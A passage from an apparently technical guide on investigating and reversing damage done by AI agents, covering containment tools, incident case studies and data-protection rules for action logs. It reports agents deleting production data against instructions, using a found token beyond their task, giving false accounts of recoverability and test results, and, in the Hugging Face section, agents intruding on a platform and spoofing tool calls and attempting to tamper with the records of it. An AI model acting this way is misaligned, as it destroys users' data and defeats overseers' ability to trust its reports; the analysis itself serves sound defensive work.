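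### Holding effects back until commit

Compensation is unnecessary if the outside action never happened. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole agent task as one transaction. It puts changes to local files in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. Checking the whole task matters when each step looks harmless on its own, for example when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and sends the summary to a chat channel.

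If the check passes, Cordon writes a manifest of the planned changes. It applies the local changes only if the manifest still matches the waiting files, then releases the messages. If the check fails, Cordon discards the changes and the messages, so nobody needs to send a correction.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a similar unit for agents that analyse data. The unit's effects either pass validation or are subject to rollback or compensation.

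Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower. When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon completed about as many as the plain agent.

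A separate test ran five scripted mistakes three times each. Cordon rolled back the mistakes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any trial. Adding Git's cleanup command allowed work to resume in 12 trials, and changed file permissions caused the remaining failures. The test didn't include later edits by other people, which are the main difficulty in the retailer's repair.

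Cordon would have held back the agent's emails, but it would have stopped the 28 wrong price cuts only if a rule or a reviewer had compared the 40 changes with the request for 12. If the reviewer had approved all 40 changes, Cordon would have released the emails, and the retailer would still have had to send a correction.

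## What agents said and what the records showed in destructive incidents

Every repair starts from a list of changes. Asking the agent is the quickest way to get one, but its answer is weak evidence because the model writes it from the text in its context, which may be missing much of what happened.

If someone asks the retailer's agent what it changed, the agent may leave out the deleted folder, because the script returned only "done". The agent may also answer that it changed 12 prices if the harness has shortened the conversation to a summary such as "cut the requested prices by 10%".

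The question can also shape the answer. A model asked "Why did you delete the folder?" will usually give a plausible reason, whether or not it had that reason at the time.

### What 290 public reports contain

The 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected also show how agents reacted to the damage. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

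They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The figures on consequences cover the first two groups, and each one excludes reports that didn't give the relevant information:

- **The agent's reaction.** In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account.
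- **The user's awareness.** 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later. The other 8% were still unaware, and security researchers reported those cases.
- **Recovery.** 31% of cases were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

In one of the reports, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

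These percentages describe reported incidents, which differ from what agents usually do. Someone who loses a month of work is more likely to open a GitHub issue than someone who restores a file in ten seconds, so the 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. People also rarely report mistakes that an agent notices and fixes itself, which raises the share of unaware agents. Undiscovered damage is missing too, which lowers that share. Many of the demonstrated attacks are meant to go unnoticed, which further complicates the percentages.

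The labels also have some uncertainty. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

#### Did the agents lie?

Zhong and colleagues say that the agents in the 11% group "actively" lied. Their examples are an agent that claimed to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none, one that generated fake test results, and one that made up recovery steps. A lie normally requires the speaker to know the statement is false, and a public report rarely contains enough evidence to show that.

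The trajectory can help show whether the agent knew its statement was false. If a test returned "12 failed" and the agent then reported that all tests passed, it contradicted text it had received. If it never ran the tests, it had no basis for the claim. The made-up recovery steps might only be a bad guess about an unfamiliar product. "False account" is the better label for the whole group, and "lie" fits only the cases where the agent's earlier reasoning shows that it knew otherwise.

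### Replit: the rollback that worked

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software through conversation, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent not to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

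The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. But the same passage described rollbacks as affecting the development environment, so it wasn't clear that they covered a live database. Analytics India Magazine reports that Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, later promised that agents would have to consult the company's internal documentation. His promise suggests that this agent hadn't done so. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the rollback.

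Whichever was true, the important question for the recovery was whether the agent had looked at the list of stored versions before saying they were gone, and the trajectory would show that.

Analytics India Magazine also wrote that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". The successful rollback shows that the deletion was reversible. The article may have treated the agent's messages as logs, an easy mistake because a trajectory stores the model's statements next to its tool results. The stored message proves that the agent made the claim, but doesn't make the claim more reliable.

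### PocketOS: a confession and two other accounts

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider.

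Railway's version is in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The three accounts compare as follows:

| Question | The agent, when asked why | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Deleted a volume, assuming that this would affect only staging | Deleted the production volume and its backups in one request | Deleted the production volume in one authenticated request |
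| What made it possible? | It guessed instead of checking | The token could do far more than he knew, and Railway asked for no confirmation | The token had access to the whole account, and an older part of the API deleted volumes immediately |
| Was the data lost? | Called the deletion irreversible | The newest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered all of it |

The best evidence is the deletion request, which Crane and Abdelwahab both print. It specifies the operation and the volume but not the environment, so it can't show whether the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging. Any reasoning the agent recorded before the request might show that.

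Parts of the confession can be checked against the trajectory, such as the agent's statement that it hadn't verified whether several environments shared the volume. Its claim to have violated every principle it was given seems exaggerated, because the rule it quoted forbids destructive Git commands, and deleting a volume isn't one. The confession is therefore a poor guide to which safeguards applied, though the deletion was still a serious mistake, and nobody had asked for it.

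#### The data comes back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable in the UI". He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery, which came after early messages from Railway had suggested that neither the database nor its backups could be saved.

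Crane's belief that the backups were gone was reasonable, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. When another customer asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) about a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway's changelog entry *Undoable deletes* (2026), published after the PocketOS incident, says the old behaviour had "no recovery path" and announces that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours. Customers could not undo the deletion themselves, but in at least one case Railway still had the data.

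Early reports can therefore overstate permanent loss. Anyone who classified this case from Crane's first post would have counted it as unrecoverable. The incident happened after Zhong and colleagues stopped collecting cases, but their 40% may include similar ones where the data was recovered later and nobody updated the report.

The late recovery probably also created the problem the retailer faces. By then PocketOS's customers were working on the restored backup, and any bookings they had entered there would be missing from the recovered database, so someone would have had to merge the two databases.

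Abdelwahab also had a stake in how the incident was described, since Railway's reputation was at risk. The two companies disagree, for example, about whether Railway's tokens could be limited to one environment. Crane writes that they couldn't, while Abdelwahab lists a type that could and blames the way customers create tokens. Railway's token settings from that week would be better evidence than either post.

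### Gemini CLI: files moved to a folder that didn't exist

In another case from July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a new folder after wrongly treating the folder's creation as successful. A report in the AI Incident Database summarises the analysis by the user, Gupta. The Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file received the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

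When Gupta asked the agent to undo its changes, it searched for the files in the missing folder, then wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". The Hacker News thread *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, started by anuraag2601, quotes the agent's diagnosis that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently".

Unlike the apology, the diagnosis is useful for a repair. The word "likely" shows that it was a guess, but anyone could check it by looking for the folder, and could then test Gupta's explanation by repeating the commands on copies of some files. If the agent had listed the folder's contents after the first move, it could have noticed the problem before losing any files.

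### Hugging Face: reconstructing a very large incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Several organisations then reconstructed the events from different records.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of how it reconstructed the agents' actions. The company recovered logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used and reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. It then matched these with logs from its own platform. Agreement between the two sets of logs is strong evidence because one records what the agents ran and the other records what reached Hugging Face's systems. The 17,600 figure includes only the actions that the company could recover.

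OpenAI investigated from the agents' side and had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. It also invited in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

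#### What the records could settle

The METR team could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so it could work out which agents had cooperated without relying on their later summaries. To test how complete their records were, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts themselves contained a bit over 90% of it, because many had gaps.

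The retailer could run the same kind of test by picking 20 changes from the database's stream and looking for each one in the harness's log.

The order of events was less certain. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the team had to estimate when each action happened. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

#### What stayed uncertain

About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, where the command shown in the transcript was not the one that ran. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they note that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. A hash chain can't reveal a call that was spoofed before the recorder stored it, but a system-call trace collected outside the agent's machine might.

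The message board had a similar weakness because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones. It considers significant tampering unlikely but can't rule it out.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious. An analysis agent's account of a trajectory therefore has some of the same problems as the original agent's own account.

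#### Signs that came early

OpenAI had relevant records weeks before it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the alert to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. It found evidence that its agents were responsible on 20 July.

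OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It could still review those signals later because its staff, after finding signs of a related compromise on 5 July, had taken the affected system offline and preserved its storage. If they had wiped and reinstalled it instead, some of the earlier history might have been lost before anyone knew it mattered.

### What an agent's account is good for

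Investigators can use an agent's account to decide where to search. Replit's agent said it had panicked after receiving empty query results. Nobody can verify the panic, but an investigator can look for queries that returned nothing shortly before the deletion. When an agent mentions a token, the investigator can search the provider's log for everything else done with that token.

It helps to ask the agent for specifics, such as a list of every file, table, account and message it changed, with the tool result that shows each change. Someone can check those claims one by one, whereas asking "What went wrong?" mostly produces an apology. Investigators can use the agent's answer to add objects to the write set, but should never use it to remove them.

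An agent's account of its actions can help separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. The file record would show what was deleted, but the agent's stated aim explains the mistake and suggests that the user may still want the file named `~` deleted.

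Reasoning recorded before an action is better evidence of the agent's aim than an explanation written afterwards, because the agent didn't yet know the outcome. But this reasoning still doesn't reliably predict what the agent does. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested coding agents with malicious memory files and compared what the agents said with the code they wrote. The agents produced insecure code both when they flagged the file and when they didn't mention it. The memory files changed the share of secure code by at most 8 percentage points, in either direction, so the study is better evidence about the agents' statements than about the danger of such files. A warning in the trajectory is therefore no reason to skip checking the files the agent wrote afterwards.

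### When the sources disagree

The sources should rank by how directly they recorded the change and whether the agent could have altered them. From strongest to weakest:

1. The object as it is now, for questions about its present state.
2. The record kept by the system that made the change, such as the database's change stream, the provider's audit log or a file-system journal.
3. A system-call trace.
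4. The tool calls and results in the harness's log.
5. The agent's reasoning from before the action, for what it was trying to do.
6. Any later explanation, by the agent or by another model that has read the logs.

A record that the agent could have edited ranks lower as evidence. The reliability of people's accounts depends on what they could know. Crane, for example, could tell which bookings were missing from his system, but not what Railway had in off-site storage.

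The ranking applies when entries conflict, not when one is missing. If the agent's report lists a change to a third price file but the file record doesn't, someone should compare that file with an older copy, because the recorder may have skipped that file. If the agent's report lists 12 price changes and the database's stream lists 40, the repair has to cover all 40.

None of these sources can prove that lost data can't be recovered. Even if the agent or the support desk has called the loss permanent, the retailer should try a restore on a separate copy, then ask the provider about backups that customers can't see.

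## Secrets, personal data and retention periods in action logs

The records that a repair depends on often contain passwords, access keys and customers' details. Leaving these out would make a log safer to keep but often less useful, because the parts that help most with reversal are also the most sensitive:

| What the log keeps | Why a repair needs it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full arguments of tool calls | To find out what the agent changed | A database password in a connection command |
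| Before-images of rows | To put old values back | A customer's name, address and phone number, even if the agent changed only one of them |
| Copies of files | To restore files after a shell command | Access keys in a settings file |
| Tool output | To check whether a call worked | Anything the program printed |

### How secrets get into the records

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched 45 real coding-agent sessions from one developer's computer. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 of the 102,233 records, across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those 1,326 records were the developer's own prompts. The other 1,282 were messages from the agent or arguments of its tool calls, because the agent repeated secrets and passed them into commands. The strings included 208 that matched a known token format with high confidence, but these contained only five different tokens. Deleting one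 record therefore does little about a leaked token, and the developer has to replace the token. One developer's sessions can't show how common this is elsewhere.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of 230,935 agent sessions, describes how secrets often enter action logs. Users paste in a settings file containing a key, and the agent then uses the key in its next tool call. In 1,758 sessions, users also pasted internal details such as server and bucket names, which aren't secrets but could help an intruder.

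Secrets can also enter a log without anyone typing them. In an example from *SlotGuard* (2026), a debugging command listed the running programs, and one program's command line contained an Azure key as a fallback value. A scanner that looks only for simple assignments such as `api_key=...` could miss it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined add-on packages for agents, called skills, and traced 1,007 of 1,371 credential problems to console logs, debug output and API responses. Harnesses usually capture such output.

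File copies are a risk because many settings files contain keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, partly because the documentation for MCP servers often recommends putting them there. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the files were on public GitHub and 2,117 of the secrets were valid. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such counts depend on what the detector recognises and how it handles duplicates.

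Logs can stay dangerous for years because the secrets in them may still work. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers action logs that contain data about identifiable people. Under Article 5, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, for example when the company no longer needs their data. The exceptions include data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, but not data it keeps only because an old value might be useful later.

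However, the GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, and Article 32 lists the ability to restore it after an incident as a possible security measure. The retailer therefore has a good reason to keep before-images of customer records for a limited time. It's harder to justify keeping whole rows when the agent changed one column, or keeping them indefinitely.

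The most detailed guidance on agents is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It points out that an agent's logs contain data about its users and about the people whose data it processes, possibly including people whose data it should never have accessed. The logs must be set up so that people can exercise their rights over this data. Outside services may store personal data in their own logs, so the retailer may have to pass an erasure request on to its tracing platform or model provider.

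The AEPD also wants some agent actions to be reversible by design, so some logging is needed. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* summarises the recommended measures as limiting logs, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting retention periods. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* adds that good logging can help with compliance, because it shows where personal data came from and how long the company should keep it. But Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* warns that too much logging can become intrusive monitoring. That risk extends to employees, whose prompts are in the trajectory.

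Other regulators have published less on logs. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor agent logs, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). The ICO plans dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026).

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control.

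The duties for many systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and it entered into force only six days before that date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
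| Regulated products, and safety components in them, under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications would usually be high-risk, but the retailer's pricing agent isn't, and neither is an ordinary coding agent, even if it can delete a live database. The amendment also clarifies that a system intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience isn't a safety component. It includes "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't make agents high-risk.

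Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It doesn't require before-images, so a log could comply and still be no use for restoring anything.

#### When the two laws conflict

Suppose a bank's loan agent changes an applicant's address, and the applicant asks for erasure two months later. The AI Act and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that the bank needs to meet a legal obligation.

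On a sensible reading, the bank should keep the event for six months, with an applicant number instead of a name, but erase the old address because Article 12 doesn't require the bank to keep it. If the agent had changed the applicant's income, the old figure might be needed to explain the loan decision, and the bank would have a stronger case for keeping it.

datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That is reasonable for high-risk systems, but the retailer can't use it to justify keeping customer data from its pricing agent.

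### Removing secrets before they reach the log

The simplest protection is redaction, where the harness replaces a secret with a placeholder before writing the entry. Redaction doesn't make an action harder to reverse if the agent used the secret without changing it. For example, undoing the price cut doesn't require the agent's database password, because the repair runs under its own account.

If the agent overwrote a secret, the before-image contains the old secret. The retailer can usually issue a new access key instead of restoring the old one, so the log can still redact access keys. But a new encryption key can't decrypt data that was encrypted with the old one, so the harness should keep old encryption keys in protected storage.

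Soei, the recorder built by Khan and K S, keeps only approved fields and replaces anything in them that looks like a credential. The resulting log was 20% of the original size and contained no strings that looked like credentials. This is mostly because Soei leaves out all prompts, commands and file contents, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would clean a fuller log. The log also doesn't store the old values needed to reverse a change, and its file paths are unreadable without a separate table that translates them back.

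### Vaults and one key per person

Redaction is poorly suited to customer data, because a repair may need the old address. A **vault** is a separate, better protected store for such values. The log contains a stand-in such as `addr-5f2c`, which the repair program uses to look up the real address in the vault. To erase the address, the retailer deletes the vault entry and leaves the log unchanged.

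*SlotGuard* uses a similar method for credentials. The transcript contains a fake key in the same format as the real one, and a local table supplies the real key when the command runs. That table only has to last for the session, but a vault used for repairs has to last as long as the before-images would. The retailer also needs to back up the vault, because losing it would mean losing every old value in it.

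With **one encryption key per person**, the harness encrypts each before-image with the key of the customer it describes. To erase a customer's data, the retailer destroys her key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups, whereas with a vault the retailer has to find and delete each copy. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 MB.

Until the retailer destroys a customer's key, this method does not limit which changes can be reversed. Afterwards, nobody can use that customer's before-images, even if the key was destroyed by mistake. The retailer therefore needs backups of the keys, but restoring a backup must not bring back a key that the retailer destroyed on purpose.

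Some records concern several people. A gift order includes the buyer's and the recipient's addresses, so the harness has to encrypt each with a different key. Free text is harder because a customer-service note might mention anyone.

Destroying a key is also less certain to count as erasure in law. Dastra (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's regulators, has adopted final guidelines on blockchains. Blockchain records, like action logs, are hard to delete, so these guidelines are a good starting point for the retailer's lawyers.

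### What a fingerprint still reveals

If a hash-chained log contains a customer's address, deleting the address breaks the chain. The harness can avoid this by storing the address elsewhere and logging only its fingerprint, so that the retailer can delete the address without changing the log. The retailer can still use the fingerprint to check whether an address on an old invoice matches the deleted one, but can't use it to recover the address.

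However, someone can recover an easily guessed value from its fingerprint by testing every possibility. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion fingerprints per second needs at most ten seconds to find the right one. A date of birth in the past century is much easier to find because there are only about 36,500 possibilities.

The usual defence is a salt, a long random value that the harness combines with the phone number before computing the fingerprint. If the salt is in the log, an attacker can include it in every guess. The harness should instead store the salt with the phone number and destroy both together, after which nobody can test guesses.

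Each value also needs its own salt. With a shared salt, the same phone number always produces the same fingerprint, so a reader could tell that two entries concern the same customer. Dastra says the EDPB's approach to anonymisation rests on three criteria: nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. A plain fingerprint of a phone number would fail the first two and probably the third.

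### When a repair brings back erased data

Suppose another of the retailer's agents tidies up the customer table. On day 1 it changes Ms Adler's address to a wrong one and deletes Mr Brandt's row as a supposed duplicate. The before-images contain both complete rows. Both customers ask for erasure, and the retailer meets their requests on day 20. On day 30 an employee notices the agent's mistakes and starts a repair:

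| Step | Ms Adler | Mr Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the agent's mistake | Wrong address | Deleted row |
| Day 20: the retailer handles the request | Deletes her row | Finds no row and tells him his data is gone |
| Day 30: repair that writes back whole rows without checking | Her row returns | His row returns |
| Day 30: repair that compares values first | The row is missing, which isn't how the agent left it, so a person decides | The row is missing, just as the agent left it, so it returns |
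| Day 30: repair that also checks a list of erasures | Her row stays deleted | His row stays deleted |

Comparing values fails for Mr Brandt because his erasure and the agent's deletion have the same result. The retailer's answer to him on day 20 was also wrong, since his details were still in the before-image.

The retailer should therefore search its before-images as well as its live tables when it handles an erasure request. If it had deleted both before-images or destroyed both customers' keys on day 20, the repair would have had nothing to restore. But a copy may still exist in a backup or an investigator's folder, so the retailer also needs the list of erasures.

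Each entry on the list contains a customer number, the date of the erasure and the tables it covers. The repair program checks the list in the same transaction as each write, so that no new erasure can occur between the check and the write. After restoring a backup, the retailer applies the list before anyone uses the restored data.

The list has to be stored outside the database it protects. Otherwise, restoring a backup from day 10 would also restore a version of the list without the erasures from day 20. Customer numbers work better than email addresses because Ms Adler might open a new account on day 25, and a list based on her email address could block or delete it. The list is itself personal data, so the retailer should remove her entry once every copy from before day 20 has expired.

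Ding and colleagues include both deletion propagation and rollback traceability among the properties that an agent's stored state should preserve. The retailer has to test them together because, as Mr Brandt's case shows, a repair that correctly reverses the agent's deletion can also undo the erasure of a customer's data.

### Who can read the old values

Few people need to see the old values while they are kept. The repair program can restore most rows without showing the old values to anyone, and an employee needs to see only the values in rows that require a decision. Each time someone reads an old value, the system should log the reader, the reason and the customer number, but not the value itself, because logging it would create another copy.

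Logging access lets the retailer find out who looked at a customer's data, though it doesn't prevent misuse. It doesn't make changes harder to reverse, but if reading old values also requires approval, an urgent repair may have to wait. A monitoring system like the one the ICO suggests could usually work with the operations, times and customer numbers alone.

### Choosing a retention period

A before-image is useful only if it still exists when someone discovers the damage. Most users in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected noticed the harm immediately, but many of those cases involved missing files or databases. A wrong value can go unnoticed until someone uses it. The retailer should therefore base the retention period for each table on the next regular event that would reveal a mistake, with some extra time for the repair:

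| Data | When a mistake would probably surface | Possible retention of old values |
|---|---|---|
| Customer addresses | The next delivery, often within weeks | 60 days |
| Suppliers' bank details | The next monthly payment | 60 days |
| Stock counts | The quarterly stocktake | 120 days |
| Tax categories of products | The annual accounts | 15 months |

The two longest retention periods are for data that isn't about people, so they raise few privacy concerns. A single period for the whole log would keep addresses too long or delete tax categories too early.

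Keeping customer data longer usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose the retailer's agents change 2,000 customer rows a day, and people discover 95% of the mistakes within 60 days and 98% within 180. Extending retention from 60 to 180 days would make another 3% of mistakes reversible but increase the stored before-images from 120,000 to 360,000. The retailer can estimate its own figures by recording how long each mistake took to discover. The estimate will be somewhat too optimistic because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has found.

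The retailer can also use **tiered retention**, which deletes the most sensitive parts of an entry first. After 60 days, the harness deletes a customer's old address but keeps the session, time and customer number for another four months. If someone discovers a mistake in that period, the retailer can no longer restore the address from the log, but it still knows which customers to ask for it.

The retailer has to keep the harness's log, like the traces, for as long as it keeps the old values. Otherwise it may still have an old address but not know whether the agent or an employee changed it.

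When the retailer copies records for a repair, the copy should cover only the affected objects and have an end date. Without an end date, it could outlast all the retention periods. If a customer asks for erasure in the meantime, the exception for legal claims may let the retailer keep the data it needs for a claim, but it doesn't justify keeping the rest of the copy.
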